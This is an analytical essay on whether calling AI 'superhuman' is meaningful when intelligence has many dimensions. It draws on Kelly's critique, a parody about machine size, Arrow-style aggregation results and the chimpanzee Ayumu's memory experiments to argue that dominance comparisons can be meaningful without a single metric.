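# What "Superhuman" Means When There Is No Single Measure of Intelligence

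## The claim that "larger than human" means nothing without a metric

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call a system superhuman when it outperforms people. Hardly anyone objects to the word for a single task with a score, such as chess. Critics object when writers apply it to intelligence as a whole and predict machines that are simply smarter than humans. People and machines can each do many things, but their strengths differ. Some critics therefore think the prediction is false, while others think it has no content because nobody has named the scale on which machines would surpass humans.

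A *metric* is a rule for scoring things on one property, such as height or the share of test questions answered correctly. A system's *profile* is its list of separate scores, one for each metric. An *index* combines several metrics into one number, using weights that a person or procedure has chosen. One thing *dominates* another when it scores at least as high on every relevant metric and higher on at least one. The *human baseline* is the human performance that a machine has to beat, which may be that of an average person, an expert, the best person, a team, or a person with tools.

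### A parody about size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodies arguments that superhuman AI is impossible by replacing "intelligence" with "largeness". It gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that the human body is too complex for anyone to build something bigger, and another is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. Three of the paper's nine authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing seriously about superintelligence.

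"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" argues in its second proof that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. A machine could match the average human in height, volume or weight, or on some compound measure such as the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such metrics, and people who talk of supersized machines have none of them in mind, so the paper concludes that their predictions are not "well-formed". It adds that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others, just as machines are now. One footnote grants that lamp posts exceed us "in narrow dimensions" but says the prediction concerns some more general notion of largeness. Another points out that humans vary considerably and that there is no accepted measure of largeness even for people.

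A container ship is larger than a person, and nobody has to choose a metric before saying so. The proof must therefore contain a mistake, and the corresponding argument about minds may contain the same one, though the parody can't establish this because minds may differ from bodies in a relevant way. It does show that having many measures isn't enough to make a comparison meaningless, so a critic of "smarter than human" needs some further fact about intelligence.

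### The serious versions

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, made the argument in earnest on 25 April, just over three weeks after the parody. His essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, and is also on his blog, The Technium. In it, he counters five assumptions about AI with five "heresies". The first reads: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

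Kelly argues that intelligence does not rise along a single line from a small animal to a genius, as sound rises in decibels. If it did, he reasons, we could place eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, on that line in the correct order. Nobody can, and zoology instead has "many different metrics for many different types of cognition". A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can, but it is dim in other ways. Machines show the same pattern. A calculator is "a genius in math", and a search engine memorizes every word on six billion web pages, a kind of thinking that people cannot do at all. Yet we do not call Google a superhuman AI, he says, because we can do many things better than it can.

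These examples support the claim that intelligence has several dimensions. They give much less support to the claim that comparison is meaningless, since each of them is a comparison. Squirrels, for example, are better than humans at remembering where the acorns are. The remark about Google is a bigger problem for Kelly's argument. He doesn't call Google "superhuman" because it is worse than us at many things, which suggests he has at least a rough idea of when the word would apply.

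Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had made a related point before Kelly, in a talk given in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Under the heading "The Argument From Wooly Definitions", he notes that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an ability to model people, proficiency with language, or correct prediction of the future. He says we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we do not know whether it is a quantity that anyone could maximize. Human-level intelligence may already be a trade-off. His claim is more careful than Kelly's, because he says only that we do not know, whereas Kelly calls the idea meaningless. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) traces an older complaint to the computer scientist Seymour Papert, who thought that AI research should model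 ordinary human activity and that aiming at superhuman functions was a fallacy. Papert's complaint is about the aims of the field, not the meaning of "superhuman".

Two 2026 papers accept most of what Kelly said about the many dimensions of intelligence but still use "superhuman", the word he wanted to retire. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls a one-dimensional measure a poor proxy for the plurality of human competence, and says "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks.) Yet it also describes systems that are superhuman at closed, well-defined tasks and brittle in open-ended situations. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for specialized systems, much as Kelly did, but includes "superhuman" in the name of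 its goal.

### Two conclusions

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own metric.
2. Nobody has established a single metric for intelligence as a whole, or a correct set of weights for an index.
3. "Smarter than" has a meaning only where such a metric or index exists.
4. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.
5. Today's machines lead humans on some metrics and trail them on others.
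6. No design can be best at everything, because a gain in one ability costs something in another.
7. So every future machine will trail humans on at least one metric.

The claim that "superhuman" has no meaning is about language, while Kelly's claim that "no one entity will do all we do better" is a forecast about engineering. They are the conclusions of two different arguments. The parody moves from the first to the second with a "surely, then", and a reader in a hurry may not notice the change.

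To check the forecast that "no machine will do all we do better," someone would compare a machine with people on each relevant metric and look for one on which people still lead. If they found none, the forecast would have failed, and the machine would dominate humans. So anyone who understands the forecast well enough to believe it also understands what a smarter-than-human machine would be. If comparisons between minds were meaningless, the forecast would be meaningless too.

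Kelly could reply that only a single overall score is meaningless and that comparisons on individual metrics are fine. This is probably what he believes, since near the end he allows that "we might discover a universal metric for intelligence", which suggests he means that we don't have one yet. But his objection would then apply only to people who rely on an overall score, and dominance does not need one. Ed Felten made a similar argument against Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, using an example from baseball, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made one using the memory of chimpanzees.

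Dominance does need a list of relevant metrics, and here the critics have a point. If any metric may go on the list, the forecast is trivially true, because any metric on which the machine leads can be reversed. A machine that scores higher on weight scores lower on lightness, so nothing ever dominates anything. The parody's compound formula is nearly as bad as a measure of size, because its ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. If two people both have a 0.9-metre waist, the formula ranks the taller one as smaller when girth is in metres, because the logarithm is negative, and as larger when girth is in centimetres. The forecast is useful only if somebody fixes the list, and which direction counts as better, before looking at the results.

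Kelly supports the forecast mainly with an engineer's maxim that a general-purpose unit cannot outperform specialized ones at their own functions. Even if the maxim is true, it implies that a general machine will lose to specialized machines, not to people, unless people are already close to the limit of what a general mind can do in some ability. Kelly might reply that they are, since he regards human intelligence as a very specific type that evolved for survival on this planet. That could be right about some abilities, but somebody would have to show it for each one.

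Kelly's comparison with industry is better evidence. After 200 years of industrial machinery, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any individual, but no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does. The comparison depends on what counts as one machine. A program that can call on a calculator, a chess engine and a search engine could be counted as one system or four, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Kelly also changes the baseline, comparing industrial machines with an average human but AI with "all we do". If "we" means everybody, a machine would have to surpass the best person in every field, which is a far harder test.

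### The definitions under attack

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the machine must beat even the cleverest person by a wide margin at every intellectual activity, the definition needs no common scale for adding chess to poetry. Good also recognized that the machines and people of his day had different strengths. In the same section, he writes that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation and that people have more imagination, though he adds that much of what looks like imagination in chess reduces to routine.

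Most later writers use the definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). The AI Alignment Forum entry *Superintelligence*, edited by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, quotes his 1997 version, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which compares the intellect with the best human brains rather than with humans in general. Wilks quotes a third version, about "many very general cognitive domains", and says Bostrom concedes that it is vague. Wilks points out that the word "many" is necessary because computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess.

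So Kelly may be right that Bostrom draws intelligence as a single line on a graph, but the definition does not depend on the graph. The words "virtually all" also weaken the forecast as an objection. If every future machine trailed humans at something, none would meet Good's definition, which allows no exceptions, but a machine could still meet Bostrom's if the exceptions were few. Bostrom's definition leaves open how few they must be.

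### Four readings of "superhuman"

People who use the word can mean at least four things by it, and the objection about metrics bears on each of them differently.

The most demanding sense is *ahead on every relevant metric*, which is Good's sense and, slightly loosened, Bostrom's. The more recent *From AGI to ASI* uses a similar standard. It requires superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains", which rules out AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The first AGI, which the paper describes as a system at roughly the level of the median human, will already be superhuman on many tasks without being a superintelligence.

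*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns this reading into arithmetic. It groups tasks into families and sets an AI agent against ensembles of human experts, or the best automated systems, under identical constraints. For each family it takes the agent's average quality minus the experts', and divides by the standard error of that difference:

m = (q_agent − q_experts) / σ

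σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The agent counts as ahead in a family when m reaches a threshold, for example 2, and its coverage is the share of families in which it is ahead. To count as superintelligent, the agent must surpass the experts in every family tested and meet conditions on self-improvement, coordination and embodiment. Suppose that a family has 25 tasks and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then σ is 2, and a lead of 4 points reaches the threshold of 2. With 2,500 tasks, σ falls to 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 points is enough. The formula therefore detects leads that are unlikely to be luck, even small ones, whereas Good's "far" and Bostrom's "greatly" require a large lead. It also doesn't determine which families to test.

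Kelly's objection applies most strongly to the reading *ahead on an index*, because the weights can decide the winner. Suppose a squirrel scores 100 for remembering caches and 10 for everything else, while a human scores 20 and 80. With equal weights, the squirrel wins 55 to 50. If caches get a weight of 0.4 and everything else gets 0.6, the human wins 56 to 46, even though neither animal has changed. Anyone who reports such a result should justify the weights.

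Another meaning is *ahead at a named task*, which covers Kelly's calculator and the parody's lamp post. *AI as IA* (2025) says that Bostrom envisages "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one cognitive domain and are of no use outside it. Its example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kelly does not dispute such claims, since he holds that artificial minds "already exceed humans in certain dimensions". The objection about metrics no longer applies once somebody has named the task, the scoring rule and the human opponent.

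The last reading, *ahead in what it can bring about*, is about results in the world, not test scores. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine's annual question, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. This is the sense of "smarter" that makes people worry about machines. Sceptics dispute the link between intelligence and power on factual grounds. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking failing to talk his cat into a carrier, and recalls the Australian troops who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. These examples are reasons to doubt that intelligence always brings power, and they show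 how much depends on the opponent and on each side's tools, but they do not make the comparison meaningless. Despite his doubts about defining intelligence, Cegłowski grants Hawking an "overpowering advantage in intelligence" over the cat without first choosing a metric.

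## Body size: when many measures give one answer

Garfinkel and colleagues are right that largeness has infinitely many possible metrics, but we can still call a container ship larger than a person. One of the biggest ships is roughly 60 metres high, with a mass of 200,000 tonnes and a volume of 500,000 cubic metres. A person might be 1.7 metres tall, with a mass of 70 kilograms and a volume of 0.07 cubic metres. The ship is larger on all three metrics.

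Now take any index f that goes up whenever one of the three numbers goes up and the others stay the same. Start with the person's figures and swap in the ship's, one at a time:

f(1.7 m, 70 kg, 0.07 m³) < f(60 m, 70 kg, 0.07 m³)

< f(60 m, 200,000 t, 0.07 m³) < f(60 m, 200,000 t, 500,000 m³)

Each swap raises one number and therefore raises the index, so the ship comes out larger. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so it holds for weighted averages, products and any other formula that rises with each metric, whether there are three metrics or thirty.

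The parody's forecast that any machine will be larger than a person on some metrics and smaller on others fits a lamp post, which is taller but narrower. It is wrong about a container ship, which is larger on all of them.

The proof covers only formulas that rise with every metric. This excludes formulas such as body mass index, which divides mass by the square of height and so, for a given mass, falls as height rises. But doctors use body mass index to judge whether a person's weight suits their height, not how large the person is.

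### When each side leads on something

Suppose instead that A leads B on one metric and B leads A on another. Then an index that adds up the metrics can favour either of them, depending on the weights. Write d for A's score minus B's score on each metric, and w for the metric's weight. A wins when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

Suppose A leads on metric 1, so d₁ is positive. If metric 1 gets almost all the weight and the other metrics share the rest, the sum approaches d₁ as their share shrinks, so A wins once that share is small enough. Putting almost all the weight on a metric where B leads makes B win for the same reason. Together with the proof about the ship, this means that A wins under every set of positive weights exactly when A dominates B.

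A carbon-fibre mast shows how this works in practice.

| | Height | Mass | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.7 m | 70 kg | 0.07 m³ |
| Mast | 10 m | 20 kg | 0.012 m³ |
| Mast divided by person | 5.88 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Metres can't be added to kilograms, but the ratios in the bottom row have no units, so they can be averaged. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 2.1, so by that index the mast is larger than the person. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.66, so by that index the person is larger than the mast. Both indices use the same measurements and rise with every metric.

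The arithmetic mean has a defect here, because its answer depends on which way we divide. If we divide the person's figures by the mast's, instead of the other way round, the ratios are 0.17, 3.5 and 5.83, with a mean of about 3.2, and now the person comes out larger. The geometric mean gives the same answer whichever way we divide, which is a reason to prefer it. But its answer still depends on how we weight the measures. The mast comes out larger if height gets more than about 0.46 of the weight and the other two share the rest equally.

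The choice of metrics can also change which object counts as larger. Without volume, the geometric mean is about 1.3 and the mast is larger. Mass and volume both measure how much stuff there is, so an index that includes both counts that twice and height only once. The result also depends on how volume is defined. The figure of 0.012 cubic metres covers only the carbon fibre. If the mast is a hollow tube 12 centimetres across, the tube and the air inside it take up about 0.113 cubic metres, which is more than the person does, and the geometric mean of all three ratios rises to about 1.4.

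People do not have to agree on exact weights to get an answer, though. If everyone accepts the geometric mean of the original figures and gives height no more than 0.4 of the total weighting, the person is larger however they divide the rest.

The comparison also depends on whether the human baseline is one person or a team. In their third mock proof, Garfinkel and colleagues point out that people can climb on each other's shoulders, and cite a record of 12 metres. A human tower of that height would beat the mast on height, mass and volume, while one person would not beat it on all three.

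### The largest organism

Biologists have a real dispute of this kind over which organism is the largest. The usual candidates are the blue whale, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah known as Pando, and a honey fungus in the Malheur National Forest in Oregon. A blue whale can be about 30 metres long and weigh well over 100 tonnes. Pando consists of tens of thousands of genetically identical stems that grew from one root system. It covers about 43 hectares, and its mass is usually estimated at about 6,000 tonnes. The fungus spreads through the soil under about 965 hectares. Estimates of its mass vary widely, and some are in the tens of thousands of tonnes.

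If Pando is one organism, it is larger than the whale in mass, volume, area and longest dimension, and it is hard to think of a measure of size by which the whale is larger. Someone who still thinks the whale is larger has to argue that Pando is a colony of many trees, which is a disagreement about what counts as one organism. People can disagree in the same way about what counts as one machine.

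Pando and the fungus are harder to compare. The fungus covers about 22 times the area, but the aspens are far taller than anything the fungus produces above ground. We can't yet compare them reliably by mass, because nobody has dug up the fungus and weighed it. Better data could show which is heavier, but we would still have to decide whether height should count. If only height counted, a coast redwood of more than 110 metres would rank above all of them.

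Being the largest is also a stricter standard than being larger than one rival. To be the largest on every metric, an organism must exceed every other organism, including the redwood, whereas a machine that is smarter than humans has to surpass only humans.

### Which metrics count as size

Even the conclusion that the ship is larger than the person depends on which metrics are included. A ship floats because its average density is lower than that of water, and a person is about as dense as water. The figures above give a density of 400 kilograms per cubic metre for the ship and 1,000 for the person. If density counts as a metric of size, the ship no longer leads on every metric, and some set of weights makes the person larger. Including compactness, in the sense of fitting into a small space, would have the same effect.

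A good reason to leave both off the list is that adding a part to something should never make it smaller. Adding a part never reduces height, mass or volume, but it can reduce density. A steel anchor is much denser than the ship that carries it, so if density counted as size, the ship would not dominate its anchor. The parody's joke that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone relies on the same principle. The principle is sound, but it doesn't show that the machine is smaller than the human.

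Suppose density is included in a geometric mean, with height, mass and volume sharing the remaining weight equally. Density would need about 93 per cent of the weight before the person came out larger than the ship, and an index like that would measure little besides density. Losing on one metric therefore rules out strict dominance, but the overall ranking may still hold under any reasonable weighting.

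### "Larger" as a word with several dimensions

Philosophers of language call an adjective *multidimensional* if several underlying dimensions determine whether it applies. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) count "large" as multidimensional, with length, mass and volume among its dimensions. The linguist Christopher Kennedy had suggested that "large" refers to a city's population in some uses and to its sprawl in others. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that a speaker can also mean both at once.

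Adjectives may combine their dimensions in different ways. Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, argues that a person has to be well in every relevant respect to count as healthy, but needs only one illness to count as sick. Her evidence is the word "except", which normally marks an exception to a claim about everything. "Healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds natural, while "sick except for normal blood pressure" sounds odd. She asked native English speakers to rate sentences like these from 1 to 7, for 18 pairs of opposites, and corrected for sentences with "not" generally sounding less natural. The final score is positive for adjectives that tend to require every dimension and negative for those that tend to require just one. "Healthy" scored 2.57 and "sick" −1.83. "Intelligent" scored only 0.66, so English speakers don't seem to insist that an intelligent person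 be good at everything. These ratings cover who counts as intelligent, but not who is more intelligent than whom.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that, in other work, Sassoon proposes that someone is intelligent if they reach a threshold on enough dimensions, and tentatively extends the rule to comparisons, so that whoever passes more thresholds is more intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two things can count as equal under this rule even when one beats the other on every dimension. For example, if the thresholds for being large are 1 metre, 50 kilograms and 0.05 cubic metres, the ship and the person both pass all three, so they count as equally large.

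On their account, the context of a conversation makes only some ways of combining the dimensions *admissible*. A comparison is determinately true if it holds under all the admissible ways, determinately false if it holds under none, and indeterminate otherwise. "The ship is larger than the person" is determinately true, as long as every admissible way gives a higher total when any dimension increases. "The mast is larger than the person" is indeterminate in most conversations, but it is still meaningful, since we know which facts bear on it and what would change the answer.

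They regard such cases as vague, like the question of when a man becomes bald. Their example compares Bill with a series of possible Suzys, all with slightly worse muscles and bones than his. Each Suzy has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The early Suzys are less healthy than Bill and the late ones are at least as healthy, but nobody can say exactly where the change happens. A series of ever heavier masts would show the same vagueness in "larger".

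### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Kelly gives no proof that the dimensions of intelligence cannot be combined, but there is a theorem that might seem to supply one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of turning individual preferences into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to adjectives by letting each dimension play the part of a voter who ranks the objects. The conditions then become:

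- The method uses only the order of the objects on each dimension, and ignores how far apart they are.
- It produces a ranking of all the objects, with no gaps and no cycles.
- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- An object that is ahead on every dimension is ahead overall.
- The comparison between two objects depends only on those two.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

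No method satisfies all six if there are at least three objects and a finite number of dimensions. Majority voting, for example, fails with a wooden pole (5 metres, 10 kilograms, 0.02 cubic metres), a steel bar (2 metres, 80 kilograms, 0.01 cubic metres) and a foam cube (1 metre, 30 kilograms, 1 cubic metre). The pole exceeds the bar in height and volume, the bar exceeds the cube in height and mass, and the cube exceeds the pole in mass and volume. Each object is therefore larger than one of the others and smaller than the other, so the ranking is circular.

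If all six conditions applied to "large", we could call something large in some respect, but never large overall. Kelly believes roughly the same about intelligence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this conclusion implausible for most adjectives, because we easily apply them to things overall, so they look for a condition to give up.

One option is to allow gaps in the ranking and say that x is at least as large as y only if it is at least as large on every dimension. This dominance rule satisfies the other five conditions and still ranks the ship above the person. Arrow's theorem therefore does not undermine the claim that one thing can be larger than another in every way that matters. But the rule gives no ranking for the pair with the mast, or for any other pair in which each thing is larger on some dimension, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons have so many gaps.

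They are more inclined to drop the condition that only order counts. For length, mass and volume we know much more than the order. Zero means none, and "six times as tall" is true in feet as well as in metres. They cite a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark for dimensions where no score is negative. Suppose that a ranking is complete and free of cycles, puts an object that leads on every dimension first, doesn't jump when scores change by a tiny amount, and doesn't depend on the units chosen for each dimension. Then it must rank objects by a weighted geometric mean, or more exactly by a product of the scores, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. The arithmetic mean of the mast's ratios went wrong because it depends on the units, and dividing by the mast instead of the person is just a change of units. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so infinitely many rules remain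 admissible, and comparisons like the one between the mast and the person stay vague.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to deny that the method must work for every combination of scores. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use "intelligent" as their example: hardly anyone has extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a method that gives no answer for such a person may be good enough. They add that this helps only a little, since weaker versions of that requirement also lead to impossibility results. It would help even less with machines, which often combine abilities that rarely occur together in people.

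Intelligence may also raise a difficulty that size does not, because its dimensions may be measured on different kinds of scale. A stopwatch can show that one person took twice as long as another, but judges of poetry may only be able to rank the poems. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such cases. If the dimensions fall into groups that have no common scale, and some conditions similar to Arrow's hold, then one group must decide every comparison, and the others can't even break ties.

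Hedden and Nebel trace this result to a confusion between numbers and the quantities they stand for. If one person's figures for the length, width and height of some objects are twice another's, either that person thinks the objects are twice as large in every dimension, or they are measuring in half-inches instead of inches. Khmelnitskaya's theorem requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, because it deals only with the numbers. Hedden and Nebel agree that a change of units shouldn't affect the ranking, but they see little reason to require, for every concept, that real changes in the objects not affect it either. Without that requirement, many ways of combining the dimensions become possible. They don't say which is correct for any particular concept, so anyone who ranks minds with an overall score still has to defend the method they used.

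### Felten's baseball players

In the Princeton CITP post, Ed Felten replies to Kelly without using an overall score. He writes that playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting accurately and with power. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because they are far ahead of him in each of these skills. One mind could be more intelligent than another in the same way. Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but if it does, he expects machines to overtake us gradually, on more and more of them.

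The first commenter below the post thinks that the analogy partly begs the question. We know pretty well which skills make a good center fielder and can measure them objectively, but the commenter asks whether the same is true of intelligence. The commenter also suspects that if machine intelligence works differently from ours, we may be using one word for two things, and that people who declare the machine superior have to change the rules of the comparison.

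This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have checked that a machine dominates humans. Without a reasonably complete list of abilities, they could have missed one on which people still lead. But the claim is still meaningful, because an incomplete list is a gap in our knowledge that further research might fill. Felten didn't need a complete list to be sure about the baseball players. His list ends with "and so on", and he could have watched them play a season and compared their results with his. People could test a machine similarly by giving it whole jobs to do.

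Another commenter, NathanT, says that there are infinitely many types of intelligence and that machines will never have some of them, such as emotional intelligence. The number of types does not support his conclusion, since size also has infinitely many metrics and the ship is still bigger. He would need a convincing example of an ability that counts as a type of intelligence and that no machine could match. Emotional intelligence might be one, but he would have to show that machines can't do what it requires.

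### How size may differ from intelligence

Size is an easy case, partly because its metrics are so closely connected. If every dimension of an object doubles and the material stays the same, its height doubles and its mass and volume increase eightfold. Metrics of size can disagree only when objects differ in shape or density. In comparisons with a person, they disagreed only when the other object was an extremely thin mast, and even then the disagreement was mostly between height and the other metrics.

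Intelligence probably has many more metrics than body size, and they may be less closely correlated. If three metrics were unrelated, one of two objects picked at random would lead on all three about a quarter of the time. With twenty unrelated metrics, this would happen about once in half a million times. If the metrics always rose and fell together, one of the two would lead on all of them, however many there were. Real abilities fall between these extremes, and a large enough general advantage can produce a lead on every metric even when the metrics are only weakly correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this may not be true of machines.

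## Chimpanzee memory: an animal ahead of humans on one measure

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, beat university students at remembering where numerals had appeared on a screen. This is the best-known evidence that different measures of intelligence can produce conflicting rankings. If Ayumu was really ahead, humans do not outperform chimpanzees on every measure, even though hardly anyone doubts that humans are smarter.

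### The Kyoto experiments

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes tests on six chimpanzees at Kyoto University, three mothers and one offspring of each. Ayumu's mother, Ai, could already use Arabic numerals to label quantities. When the young chimpanzees were four, the researchers began teaching all three pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a touch screen. About a year later they turned this into a test of *working memory*, which holds information for a short time while we use it. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the first numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing succeeds once in 120 attempts with five numerals and once in 362,880 with nine. All six animals learned this *masking task*. The young ones generally did better than their mothers, and all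 three responded faster than people.

In the masking task, players can study the screen for as long as they like before touching anything. Inoue and Matsuzawa therefore devised the *limited-hold task*, in which five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appear for a fixed time before the squares cover them. They tested Ayumu, Ai and nine students with times of 650, 430 and 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for anyone to look around the screen.

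According to Milius's *Chimp Champ*, a report for *Science News*, the students were right about 80 per cent of the time at 650 milliseconds, and Ayumu did about as well. At 210 milliseconds Ayumu still scored about 79 per cent, while Ai and the students fell to between 20 and 40 per cent. The differences between Ayumu and the students were statistically significant at 430 and 210 milliseconds.

So even in the original experiment, the lead depended on how long the numerals stayed visible. Only Ayumu had that lead, as Ai scored below the students' average. Matsuzawa has since written that all three young chimpanzees did much better than humans at the limited-hold task, but the 2007 paper compares only Ayumu and Ai with the students. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* raises the possibility that Ayumu is an exceptional animal whom some exceptional people could beat. It also quotes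 Elizabeth Brannon of Duke University, who thought the results showed a major similarity between the species rather than a major difference.

### What practice changes

Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials in the limited-hold task, and each student did one. Ayumu's extra sessions can't fully explain his advantage, since his accuracy didn't drop much at short exposures even in the first session. But by then he had already spent a long time on the masking task, while the students had no practice.

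*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched the chimpanzee Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two people on five numerals shown for 650 milliseconds, 200 trials a day, five days a week, until each had done 15,000 trials. Tested at 210 milliseconds, the two scored 93 and 97 per cent, according to *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013). In a letter to *Science*, *In Practice, Chimp Memory Study Flawed* (2010), Cook and Wilson complained that journalists and scientists had uncritically repeated the claim that chimpanzees have superior memory, despite a "basic methodological error".

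It makes sense to check that Ayumu outperforms humans before trying to explain why. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu might have synaesthesia, so that each numeral evoked a colour and left a coloured afterimage. Terhune and colleagues reply that Ayumu's training involved no colours and that people with synaesthesia have only a modest advantage in memory. They add that his performance needs no extraordinary explanation, because people also do well on the task after training.

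Matsuzawa was unimpressed by the practice studies. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reports that he told the writer Virginia Morell he could not believe people had gone to such trouble over the "one thing" that chimpanzees do better. Some people who had watched Ayumu play drew a much broader conclusion than Matsuzawa's, and one said they were now officially "dumber than a chimp". That conclusion judges intelligence by a single measure.

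In *Primate Memory* (2021), Matsuzawa wrote that his group had let people repeat the test many times and that they improved, but that no human has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals in the masking task. People usually need ten to twenty seconds to memorize nine positions. His claim may well be true, but Cook and Wilson's trainees won a different test, in which they saw five numerals for a fixed time. Matsuzawa's claim is about nine numerals and includes the time a player chooses to spend looking.

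Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, tested how well people can do by putting a version of the limited-hold task online as a game. About 170 people played. On five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 of them averaged within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score. With nine numerals, 75 of 2,347 attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded, and the best player got 18 per cent right. Roberts and Quillinan compare this with reports that a chimpanzee can get 80 per cent right with eight numerals, and conclude that chimpanzees are still ahead.

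The game was easier than the original test in one way, because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps and players could work out some of them by elimination. But its players had much less practice than Cook and Wilson's two trainees. Half did no more than 24 trials, and the most persistent did 3,382. The result with nine numerals is decent evidence that chimpanzees outperform people who have had little practice, but we can't tell from it how well people would do after 15,000 trials.

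It isn't clear what equal practice would be, because the students had known the order of the numerals since childhood, while Ayumu had to learn it from the age of four. Ayumu was also the best performer of the six chimpanzees, so comparing him with an average student favors the chimpanzees. A fairer test would compare the best of each species, or the average of each, after training them until they stop improving. Trained people at least match the best chimpanzee with five numerals, but the chimpanzees may well be ahead with eight or nine.

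### What the tests measure

A high score on a memory test may also depend on something other than memory. When researchers taught chimpanzees the numerals up to 19, scores fell as the number of items grew, even when every numeral stayed visible. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* concludes that part of the decline is due to the difficulty of two-digit numerals, and that a memory test needs a control condition to subtract that part.

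*On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) estimates that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for adult humans. That would place chimpanzees at about the level of a child of four or five. Read first inferred the figure from how chimpanzees crack nuts, and the review also applies it to the numeral experiments. Collins's blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, which corrects his earlier post *Chimps 1, Humans 0*, notes that Read and colleagues also question whether the numeral task tests working memory at all.

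Other researchers reach a higher figure. Christoph Völter and colleagues (2019) had chimpanzees search for food in closed boxes, so they had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best remembered at least four items and one young chimpanzee more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children. Read and colleagues think the same data show a capacity of about two. Both sides accept the record of the searches but disagree about how to work out from it how many items a chimpanzee remembered, so more searches of the same kind may not settle the matter.

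Matsuzawa thinks that the ancestors we share with chimpanzees may have had this kind of memory and that humans lost it as they acquired language. If so, it would be a real case of the trade-off on which Kelly bases his forecast. Roberts and Quillinan tested a related idea, that numerals are hard for people because we can't help attaching meanings to them. People did worse when colours, arrows, letters and arbitrary symbols replaced the numerals, though this may be because those symbols were less familiar. Cook and Wilson's trainees also count against the trade-off, at least with five numerals, since they presumably kept their language.

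### Can anyone put animals in a line?

Nobody can rank Kelly's eight animals, which include an octopus and a blue whale, by intelligence. They make 28 pairs, and one pair that can't be ranked is enough to prevent a complete ranking, but the other 27 might still have clear answers. Some pairs may also be unranked because we know too little about the animals. Nobody has found a way to give a blue whale most of the tests that psychologists give to apes.

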